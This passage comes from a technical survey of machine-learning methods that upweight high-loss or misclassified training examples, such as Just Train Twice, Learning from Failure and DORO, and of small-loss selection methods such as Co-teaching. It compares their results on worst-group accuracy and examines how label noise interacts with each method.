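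*DataFlex* (2026) describes work by Sow and colleagues in which larger weights on high-loss samples improved convergence and overall performance. Faster convergence alone would be weak evidence that weights affect the final solution, since Xu and colleagues show that weights can change the speed of training without changing the solution it approaches.

The single-pass assumption can also fail for the text that a developer wants to upweight. *XDoGE* (2025) gives smaller languages a larger share of training by sampling their text several times. Suppose a language makes up 0.1% of a corpus but 2% of the training batches. By the time the model has processed as many tokens as the corpus contains, it has trained on that language's text about 20 times. If it starts to memorise the text, further upweighting will have less effect. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for many epochs carries the same risk.

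## Upweighting the errors of a first model

A network that fits all its training data makes no training errors, so its errors can no longer show which examples need more weight. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this problem by recording the errors early and then training a second network. Liu and colleagues designed it for datasets in which nobody has labelled the groups of the training examples. It works as follows:

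1. Train a network with ERM for T epochs.
2. Collect all the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network on the new set with ERM, and use this network for all predictions.

The best settings were T = 60 epochs and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 on the two text datasets. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so JTT still needs group labels for tuning.

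Worst-group accuracy depends on the length of the first run. On Waterbirds, it was high when the first run lasted between 40 and 60 epochs and lower when the run was shorter or longer. A network trained too briefly also gets many common cases wrong, while one trained for too long memorises the rare cases, so they drop out of the error set.

### Why early errors can reveal rare groups

JTT assumes that a network with limited training or strong regularisation learns the spurious correlation before it learns the task. If so, most of the examples the network misclassifies are ones that break the correlation, such as waterbirds on land.

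Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Learning from Failure* that a spurious attribute misleads a network only if it is easier to learn than the intended one. They coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images had the colour associated with their digit. A network trained to recognise the digits correctly classified 50.3% of test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour instead, the same correlation did almost no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%.

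The training losses showed the same difference. When the spurious attribute was easier to learn, the loss on images that matched the correlation quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on the other images rose at first, and began to fall only after the network had fitted the majority. When the spurious attribute was harder to learn, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable, so early errors would not have revealed the rare groups. Networks tend to learn wrong labels late, so an error set can also contain mislabelled examples.

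### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues used these findings in a method that they also called Learning from Failure (LfF). It trains two networks side by side and deliberately makes one of them rely on the spurious correlation. This biased network minimises a generalised cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q)/q

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. At q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its gradient and one with p = 0.01 keeps 10%. The loss therefore concentrates training on examples that the network already gets right, which is the reverse of what the focal loss does.

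The other network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but LfF multiplies each example's loss by a weight:

W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D)

In this formula, ℓ_B is the example's loss under the biased network and ℓ_D is its loss under the other network. An example with ℓ_B = 3.0 and ℓ_D = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.86, while one with ℓ_B = 0.01 and ℓ_D = 0.5 gets 0.02. The weights change throughout training, whereas JTT fixes its error set after the first run.

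On the coloured digits, LfF raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy was 49.9%, so the whole gain depended on the deliberate bias. An ordinary network also learns something about the shapes of the digits, so its losses don't separate the two kinds of image well. JTT has no special loss to keep its first network biased and relies on stopping training early or regularising strongly.

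### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM, CVaR, LfF and group DRO, and tuned every method for worst-group accuracy. Only group DRO used group labels in training. The first five columns of numbers show worst-group test accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | LfF | JTT | Group DRO | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
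| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

JTT's worst-group accuracy was 16.2 points higher than ERM's on average. It closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, although this share ranged from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points, and by as much as 7.6 points on CelebA, where group DRO's was only 2.7 points below ERM's.

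### Inside the error set

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land (87.5%), the group on which ERM did worst. These 49 images made up 19.1% of the error set, so the set had about 257 images. Liu and colleagues also report how much more common each group was in the error set than in the training data, which gives approximate counts for the other groups. The last column shows each group's share of the second network's training data with λ = 100.

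| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of error set | Share after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1% | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 27% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 19% | 16% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 53% | 48% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which fit the spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to label imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. These images still help weaken the correlation. In the original data, waterbirds make up 85% of the birds on water and 2% of those on land. Repeating the error set changes these shares to about 68% and 56%, which makes the background a weak predictor of bird type.

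JTT therefore performs almost as well as weighting the groups by hand, but its weights don't require group labels. Sampling all four groups equally, which does require them, gave 88.0% worst-group accuracy in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, compared with 86.7% for JTT.

On CivilComments, the error set mostly reflects the rarity of toxic comments. They were about 8.5 times as common in it as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned. The set made up about 11% of the data, almost exactly the share of toxic comments, so the first network had evidently classified nearly every comment as non-toxic. Repeating its errors six times raises the share of toxic comments from 11% to about 43%, which nearly balances the two labels.

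CelebA lies in between. Its error set had about 14,000 images and included 94.7% of the blond men, who made up only 9.4% of it. About three quarters of its images showed blond women, who fit the correlation but have the rarer label.

### Changing the error set

Liu and colleagues altered the Waterbirds error set to find out which of its properties matter. When they swapped each example for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%. The set's mix of groups therefore seems to matter more than which particular images the first network misclassified.

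The test is weaker for the rarest group, waterbirds on land, than for the others. The error set contains 49 of the group's 56 images, so any random selection of 49 images from the group must include at least 42 of the originals. The result is more informative about waterbirds on water, because the error set contains only 136 of those 1,057 images.

Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered accuracy by 6 points, to 80.7%. Based on the counts above, a likely reason is that the background again becomes a clue to the label, but in the opposite direction. Without the repeated copies, only about 13% of the birds on water in the second training set would be waterbirds, compared with 56% of those on land. Part of the drop may also come from settings that Liu and colleagues had tuned for the full error set.

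Another test used the true group labels to upweight both rare groups by the same factor. This reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT, even though the upweighted examples were exactly those that break the correlation. In Waterbirds, a single factor can't balance both backgrounds, because making waterbirds and landbirds equally common takes a factor of about 6 on water and about 62 on land.

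Updating the error set during the second run also changed the results. In this experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the first network for 50 epochs, then replaced the set at regular intervals with the second network's current errors.

| Interval between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 epochs | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 epochs | 86.8% | 91.4% |
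| 50 epochs | 88.6% | 93.1% |

Standard JTT, which never updates the error set, had a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% and an average accuracy of 93.3%.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, frequent updates to the error set did harm, but updating it every 50 epochs gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy than standard JTT. Their conclusion that the set needs to stay fixed is therefore broader than their results support. With frequent updates, an example loses its extra weight soon after the network learns it, much as examples do under CVaR.

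### Comparisons with equal tuning

JTT's advantage over ERM nearly disappeared when Youbi Idrissi and colleagues searched 50 combinations of settings for each method. They also tested resampling that balances only the classes, which needs no group labels in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy when group labels are again used to choose the settings.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Resampling classes |
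|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 75.6% | 82.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 67.8% | 67.5% |
| Average | 73.5% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

On Waterbirds, JTT did about as well as in the original paper, but ERM did 12.9 points better than it had there. Liu and colleagues had tried only three pairs of learning rate and ℓ2 penalty for ERM. JTT kept a clear lead over ERM only on CivilComments, where its error set is little more than the examples with the rare label, and resampling classes worked equally well. JTT also took almost twice as long per epoch. The comparison may understate JTT's performance, because 50 trials cover less of the range of its six settings than of ERM's four. JTT's CelebA result was unstable, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

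In a larger comparison, *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed group labels from validation as well. They tested 20 methods on 12 datasets and chose settings by accuracy on the worst class. Mean worst-group accuracy was 60.1% for JTT, 59.9% for ERM and 52.9% for LfF. JTT raised accuracy from 41.7% to 60.4% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, but lowered it from 57.6% to 48.3% on CelebA and from 63.2% to 51.0% on CivilComments. Even on CheXpert, weighting the classes equally did better, at 73.7%.

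The best methods in this comparison averaged about 65% to 66%. They kept the features of an ordinary network and retrained only its classifier on balanced classes. Yang and colleagues found that current methods helped with spurious correlations and rare classes, but hardly helped with attributes that were merely rare and did not help with attributes missing from the training data.

Balancing classes does not fully replace group labels. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* found that balancing groups gave consistent further gains. Balancing classes by subsampling can even do harm. In Waterbirds, discarding landbirds until the two classes are equal in size leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Class subsampling averaged 69.6% in tests by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, below ERM.

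### Later methods

Several later methods start from a first model's errors but use them differently. Correct-n-Contrast uses them to choose pairs for contrastive training, which pulls the features of some examples together and pushes others apart. Luo and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 88.9% for group DRO on CelebA. Like JTT, Correct-n-Contrast uses group labels for validation.

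Other methods measure errors on examples that the first network has not trained on, which makes memorisation less of a problem. Nguyen and colleagues observed that a network's features separated the rare Waterbirds groups better on unseen images than on its training images. They did not use an error set and instead retrained the last layer with some group labels. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) also retrains the last layer, but with weights based on the loss.

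A recent method of this type, MARLA, comes from Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. It trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and keeps the rest for a correction:

1. For each of the remaining examples, compute u = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the label.
2. Weight each example in proportion to exp(γu), where γ controls how strongly the errors count.
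3. Find the few directions in the network's feature space along which the weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the network's output scores that depends only on these directions, using the same weights.

Since u lies between 0 and 1, no example can have more than e^γ times the weight of another, which is about 7 times at γ = 2. With ten directions and two classes, the correction has only 20 parameters, so it has little capacity to memorise individual examples.

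Without group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. It improved on ERM by 6.1 points on intensive-care records, but by only 0.9 on GRACE, a registry of heart patients on which ERM already reached 93.3%. Gourabathina and colleagues found that JTT and AFR could do substantially worse than ERM on GRACE. The developers ran these tests themselves and took some of the competing results from earlier papers.

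An error set can be useful even when it is imprecise. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags examples by how sensitive a fully trained network is to perturbations. On Waterbirds, this method flagged about twice as many images as the rare groups contain, yet retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% and lowered accuracy on the common groups by one to two points. The result is preliminary because it comes from one training run on one dataset.

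Large pretrained models don't remove the need for such methods, at least judging by older models. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Without further training, it classified 36.6% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly. A linear classifier trained on its features did worse, at 7.9%. Retraining such a model twice would take a lot of compute, so Zhang and Ré trained a small network on its fixed features to bring examples of the same class together. This raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56 points across nine benchmarks, without using group labels in training.

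Many methods described as working without group labels still use them for validation. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares eight existing methods and counts only three, including ERM, as needing no group labels at all. On Waterbirds, the gap between methods with and without group labels looks small. Luo and colleagues list 88.7% for DISC, which uses no group labels, and 89.9% for group DRO. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 89.3% without group labels and 90.9% with them.

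The 89.3% depends on validation data that resemble the test data. In the Waterbirds validation set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the images and class labels alone show that the background is unreliable. A developer who doesn't know about a spurious correlation will probably have it in the validation set too.

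## How upweighting amplifies wrong labels

JTT's error sets were useful partly because most of the labels in the benchmarks were right. In the invented dataset from the first section, wrong labels outnumber rare cases. Its 10,000 examples include 100 rare ones with a loss of 2.0 and 200 mislabelled ones with a loss of 3.0. The table gives each kind's share of the total loss under four training rules. In the third row, the error set contains all 300 high-loss examples, and each is repeated 20 times.

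| Training rule | Common | Rare | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55% | 11% | 34% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1% | 21% | 77% |
| Repeated error set | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The focal loss and the error set both roughly double the rare cases' share. They also roughly double the mislabelled examples' share, which was three times as large to begin with. CVaR gives the rare cases no weight.

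The shares are smaller by other measures, but the pattern is the same. If we count examples instead of adding up losses, repeating the error set raises the mislabelled share of the training set from 2% to 25% and the rare share from 1% to 13%. The focal loss raises the mislabelled examples' share of the gradient at the output score from 16% to 64%, and the rare examples' share from 7% to 30%.

In practice, the losses of rare and mislabelled examples overlap. A waterbird that the network confidently classifies as a landbird may have a higher loss than an ambiguous image with a wrong label. The two groups' losses also fall at different times during training.

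### Patterns first, wrong labels later

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on random labels or inputs. It found that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and later memorise individual examples. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes this order to the gradients. Examples that share a pattern push the parameters in the same direction, while mislabelled examples push them in conflicting directions, so their gradients partly cancel out.

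Suppose a training set contains 100 nearly identical pictures of landbirds, of which 90 are labelled "landbird" and 10 are mislabelled "waterbird". When the network gives "landbird" a probability of 0.5, each picture pushes the output score toward its label with a strength of 0.5. The pushes total 45 toward "landbird" and 5 toward "waterbird", so the probability of "landbird" rises. They balance when it reaches 0.9, where each side totals 9. By then the loss on each mislabelled picture has risen from 0.69 to 2.3. To lower that loss without raising it on the other 90 pictures, the network has to memorise details that distinguish the 10.

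*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes the same two phases. In the first, the network often gives the correct answer even for training examples with wrong labels. In the second, it fits the wrong labels and loses this accuracy. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), many methods for noisy labels rely on the first phase and treat a consistently small loss as a sign that a label is correct.

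Upweighting makes the network memorise wrong labels earlier in training. If each of the 10 mislabelled pictures appears 20 times per epoch, the network has trained on each one 100 times after five epochs. A large enough weight can also reverse the shared pattern. With a weight of w on each mislabelled picture, the opposing gradients cancel when the network gives "landbird" a probability of 90/(90 + 10w). This is 50% at w = 9 and 8% at w = 100, so at the higher weight the network would learn that birds of this kind are waterbirds.

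For two classes and a noise rate η, the reversal happens once the weight exceeds (1 − η)/η, provided that the weight is applied to all the wrongly labeled examples and no others. The threshold is 9 at 10% noise, 4 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%. JTT used weights of 50 and 100 on the image datasets. It also stops training its first network early, when most wrongly labeled examples still have a high loss.

Human labelling errors are less random than artificial noise. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected human labels for CIFAR-10 and found that networks memorised the wrong ones more easily than artificial noise at the same rate. According to the paper, this is because people tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images. Similar images can then get the same wrong label and form a pattern, as with the three landbird species that Waterbirds labels as waterbirds. Experiments that flip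 labels at random may therefore not show the effects of real errors.

### The precedent in boosting

The problem is older than deep learning. AdaBoost, the best-known form of boosting, trains many simple classifiers in sequence and combines them into one. After each round, it raises the weights of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong. If that classifier has a weighted error rate of 20%, AdaBoost multiplies those examples' weights by 4 relative to the rest. An example that five such classifiers in a row get wrong ends up with 1,024 times the weight of one that all five get right.

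*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) calls AdaBoost's sensitivity to random label noise "well documented". The LogitBoost variant uses the logistic loss, which grows more slowly than AdaBoost's exponential loss on badly misclassified examples. Researchers consider LogitBoost less sensitive to label noise, but it also fails at high noise levels.

*The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates a result that Long and Servedio proved about such methods. For any loss that is a smooth, convex and decreasing function of the margin, such as the exponential or logistic loss, and any noise rate between 0 and 50%, there is a classification problem on which minimising the loss on the noisy labels gives a classifier no better than chance. The slope of a convex decreasing function never flattens as the margin becomes more negative, so the example that the classifier gets most wrong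 always gets at least as much weight as any other. BrownBoost uses a non-convex loss to avoid this, and the 2014 paper found in experiments that it was more robust to noise.

The theorem concerns classifiers that add up fixed features with learned weights, and it shows only that some bad dataset exists for each loss. It also applies to ordinary cross-entropy training of such classifiers, so it is not evidence that upweighting does worse than ERM. Later authors have often read the theorem too broadly. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects their descriptions, including one that calls every method based on a convex loss "inherently ill-suited to random label noise".

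### Discarding the highest losses first

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence in *DORO*. They trained small networks on COMPAS, a dataset with 5,049 training examples, to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM, both on average and on the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

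Zhai and colleagues then trained a network with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss and repeated this four more times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both forms of DRO were accurate and stable. This doesn't show that the 1,000 removed examples were mislabelled. ERM reaches only about 69% accuracy on this task, so many of them were probably people whose behaviour was hard to predict. A second test is more informative because the researchers added the errors themselves, by flipping 20% of the labels in the reduced dataset. ERM became only slightly worse, while both forms of DRO lost much of their accuracy and stability.

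Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), changes each training step as follows:

1. Compute the losses of all examples in the batch and sort them.
2. Discard the fraction ε with the highest losses.
3. Apply CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest.

If the batch is the whole invented dataset, DORO with ε = 2% removes exactly the 200 mislabelled examples, and CVaR at α = 1% then trains on 98 of the 100 rare cases. With ε = 1%, half of the wrong labels remain and receive all the weight. With ε = 3%, DORO removes the rare cases too. DORO also relies on wrong labels having higher losses than rare cases. If the rare cases had higher losses, it would discard them first.

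The table gives test accuracy on the worst group. CelebA has 16 overlapping groups here, so its figures are not comparable with those in earlier sections.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

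DORO improved worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, although the gain for chi-squared DRO on CelebA is well within the margin of error. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.7 for ERM.

The best ε on CelebA was about 0.5%, and Zhai and colleagues guess that this is the dataset's real noise level. They used group labels in the validation data to choose models and found no satisfactory way to choose without them.

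The theoretical guarantee is weak for small groups. Let α be the smallest group's share of the data, and let σ² be an upper bound on the average squared loss on clean data. The worst group's loss is then at most three times the DORO objective or (3σ/α)√(ε/(1 − ε)), whichever is larger. But even without the guarantee, no group with a share of at least α can have an average loss above σ/√α, because its members alone would push the average squared loss above σ². The guarantee therefore improves on this bound only if ε is below about α/9. For the blond men in CelebA, this means a noise rate below about 0.1%, a fifth of the rate Zhai and colleagues suspect. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no proof of convergence, and that its filter can fail even at simply estimating a mean from contaminated data.

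### Flipped labels in Waterbirds and CelebA

In *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, Lee and colleagues (2022) flipped each training label with a fixed probability and tested ERM, Learning from Failure (LfF) and JTT. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* ran the same kind of test on group DRO and on AFR, which retrains the last layer with loss-based weights. The table combines the worst-group accuracy results from both papers.

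| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds, LfF | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| CelebA, ERM | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, LfF | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
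| CelebA, JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA, AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |

ERM's worst-group accuracy hardly changed, so the wrong labels did little damage to this measure until a method upweighted them. With 10% noise, JTT and AFR were already below ERM on Waterbirds. LfF's accuracy stayed about the same on Waterbirds but fell sharply on CelebA. Without added noise, LfF was only 2.3 points above ERM on Waterbirds, which suggests that its weights had little effect there.

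With 20% noise on Waterbirds, JTT's *average* accuracy was 13.5%, so the opposite of its answer would have been right 86.5% of the time. The landbird calculation predicts this reversal when the weight is far above the threshold of 4. It also predicts a reversal at 10% noise, but average accuracy there was still 67.0%. One possible reason is that the first network had already memorised many of the wrong labels, which kept those examples out of the error set.

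Label noise affects Group DRO because its groups depend on the labels, even though it doesn't select individual examples by loss. If the groups follow the recorded labels, 10% noise moves about 350 landbirds on land into the group of waterbirds on land, where only about 50 real members remain, so about 87% of the group is mislabelled. Group DRO has to lower the loss on this group and on the group of landbirds on land together, but both now consist mainly of landbirds on land, with opposite labels. The best compromise is to give the two labels roughly equal probability on these pictures, which may explain why worst-group accuracy fell to nearly 50%.

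These noise levels produce many errors relative to the size of the rare groups. Flipping 10% of the labels in Waterbirds creates about 480 errors, twice the number of images in its two rare groups combined. In CelebA it creates about 16,300, compared with 1,387 images of blond men. Even at the 0.5% that Zhai and colleagues suspect, CelebA would have about 800 wrong labels.

On CivilComments, group DRO fell from 69.0% to 50.1% with 30% label noise, while AFR fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%. The optimal-transport paper attributes AFR's stability to its tuning. Validation led to nearly uniform weights, so AFR mostly stopped upweighting examples with high losses, and most of its effect came from separately balancing toxic and non-toxic comments.

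### Selecting by something other than loss

Oh and colleagues also tested whether the noise or the selection rule caused the problem. Their method, END, follows JTT but repeats the examples on which the first network is most *uncertain*, regardless of their labels. A mislabelled landbird on land has a high loss, but a network that hasn't memorised it still confidently predicts "landbird", so END doesn't repeat it. A waterbird on land gives conflicting cues, so the network's prediction is more likely to be uncertain. To keep the first network from memorising wrong labels or becoming overconfident, Oh and colleagues trained it with a noise-resistant loss and a penalty on confident predictions.

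END's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.8% without added noise and 81.8% with 30% noise. On CelebA it fell from 82.6% to 77.8%. END's procedure is much the same as JTT's, except that it does not choose examples by their errors. With this change, the procedure still worked under the noise that made JTT fail.

A further test used data with naturally occurring noise. The Davis dataset contains laboratory measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, which vary with experimental conditions. Repeating the examples with the highest loss raised the worst group's mean squared error from 0.86 under ERM to 1.20, while END lowered it to 0.79. The errors varied considerably between runs, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

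The optimal-transport paper's own method, POTER, doesn't use the loss either. It compares each training image with a small reference set of correctly labelled validation images with the same recorded label, and gives more weight to images that match the set well. With 30% noise, it reached 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA.

The same paper also flipped labels only in the rare groups, and tested POTER and KNN-RAD but not group DRO or JTT. KNN-RAD corrects labels by comparing them with those of similar images, then retrains the last layer. On Waterbirds, when the share of wrong labels in the rare groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD fell from 88.1% to 7.5% and POTER fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. At 60%, wrong labels outnumber right ones within the rare groups, so a vote among similar images can replace right labels with wrong ones. Only about 3% of all the training labels are wrong at that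 level, so a low overall noise rate does not ensure that a rare group's labels are usable.

### A case in which upweighting held up

Wang and colleagues report the opposite result for their CVaR ensembles. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% or 20% of the labels flipped. The first network used only the half of each batch with the highest losses, the next three used larger fractions, and the fifth used the whole batch, as in ordinary training.

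The main test was whether disagreement between the networks could identify images from other datasets. With 20% noise, the area under the ROC curve for detecting photographs of house numbers was 88.9% with this method and 83.8% when random examples received the extra weight. At the same noise level, the network with the strongest upweighting reached a classification accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for the fifth network. Upweighting did no harm here, but its benefit shrank as noise increased. The networks' average accuracy exceeded that of an ordinary ensemble by 1.1 points with no added noise, 0.7 points at 10% noise and 0.3 points at 20%.

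Wrong labels are less dangerous in this setting than in the Waterbirds experiments. Training on half of each batch at most doubles an example's weight, whereas JTT multiplied it by 100. With 20% noise, 60% of the labels in the selected half would be right even if that half contained every wrong label. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes. If the flipped labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, mislabeled examples would need a weight above 36 before any single wrong label outweighed the right one, compared with 4 for two classes. The classes are equal in size and the experiment had no rare groups, so it could not test whether upweighting still helps such groups when labels are noisy.

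Wang and colleagues attribute their result to wrong labels producing erratic losses while examples from minority groups have consistently high ones, so that selection by loss picks minority examples more steadily. They did not count how often each kind of example was selected. The explanation also fits poorly with the order in which networks learn, since a mislabelled example should have a high loss in every epoch until the network memorises it.

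## Training on low-loss examples, and telling wrong labels from rare cases

Small-loss selection does the opposite of upweighting hard examples. It trains only on the examples with the lowest current loss. Their labels are the most likely to be right, because a network usually learns the patterns that many examples share before it memorises wrong labels.

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, worked out when a low loss indicates a correct label. They assume that the chance of a labelling error depends only on an example's true class. Suppose annotators label 55% of landbirds correctly and call the other 45% waterbirds. The network with the lowest expected cross-entropy predicts the labels in these proportions, so its loss is −log 0.55 ≈ 0.60 on a correctly labelled landbird and −log 0.45 ≈ 0.80 on a mislabelled one.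 Gui and colleagues prove that, among examples with the same recorded label, the correctly labelled ones have the lower loss if each class gets its own label more often than it gets any other label, and more often than any other class gets that label.

Their proof also covers a network close to this ideal one, but only if it is close on every input. A network that still misclassifies most waterbirds on land is far from the ideal on those images, so the guarantee does not hold for the rare group.

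### Co-teaching

The best-known form of small-loss selection comes from Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*. It trains two networks with the same architecture but different random starting points:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every example in a mini-batch.
2. Each network selects the fraction R of the batch on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Each network takes a gradient step on the examples that the *other* network selected.
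4. After each epoch, R falls until it reaches the estimated share of correct labels.

In epoch T, each network selects a fraction R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1) of the batch, where τ is the estimated noise rate. With 45% noise and batches of 128, that is about 99 examples in epoch 5 and 70 from epoch 10 on. Training starts with nearly the whole batch because an untrained network's losses contain little information about the labels, and the network has not yet memorised any wrong ones.

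The second network is meant to interrupt a feedback loop. If a single network selects a mislabelled example, training on it lowers its loss, which makes the network more likely to select it again. With two networks, the mistake returns to the network that made it only if the other network also fits the wrong label. Han and colleagues expect this to happen less often, because networks with different starting points make partly different mistakes.

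They compared Co-teaching with MentorNet, a network that guides another network's training towards examples whose labels are probably right (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024, *Tackling Noisy Labels with Network Parameter Additive Decomposition*). They used its self-paced version, which selects low-loss examples and has the feedback problem of a single network. The table also includes a loss correction method, which estimates how often each class receives each wrong label and adjusts the predictions accordingly. Symmetric noise spreads a class's wrong labels evenly over the other classes, while pair noise assigns them all to one other class. The figures are test accuracies on clean labels.

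| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Loss correction | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 49.5% | 6.6% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 48.9% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 76.3% | 84.6% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair | 32.0% | 1.6% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 25.2% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 47.6% | 61.9% | 52.1% | 54.2% |

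Co-teaching did best at the high noise rates, but its lead over MentorNet was large only on CIFAR-10 with pair noise. Loss correction did better at 20% noise. Ordinary training is a weak baseline here because its results come from the last ten of 200 epochs, after the network has memorised many wrong labels. Wang and colleagues report that stopping training early outperforms many specialised methods.

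Han and colleagues gave Co-teaching the true noise rate, which a developer would have to estimate. They also tested other drop rates on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 45% pair noise. Accuracy was 77.9% when they dropped 34% of each batch, 87.6% at 45%, 97.9% at 56% and 69.5% at 68%. The best of these rates, 56%, was well above the noise rate, so the networks had to discard some correctly labelled examples. This does little harm on MNIST because it has many similar examples of every digit.

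DivideMix, a later method, keeps the images that Co-teaching would discard. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, treats the high-loss examples as unlabelled, and trains on labels the networks predict for them. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) compiles results on Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from online shops with naturally occurring label errors. Ordinary training reached 67.2% accuracy, Co-teaching 69.2% and DivideMix 74.8%. However, the DivideMix result used balanced classes or a balanced loss, and an ordinary network with dropout reached 72.8% with the same kind of balancing. Much of DivideMix's lead over Co-teaching may therefore come from balancing.

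### What the filter removes

In the invented dataset from the first section, a drop rate of 3% removes all 200 wrong labels and all 100 rare cases. The remaining 9,700 examples are all common cases, so the network gets no training on the rare ones. As with DORO's filter, a drop rate of 2% would keep the rare cases, but only because the wrong labels in this dataset have higher loss than the rare cases.

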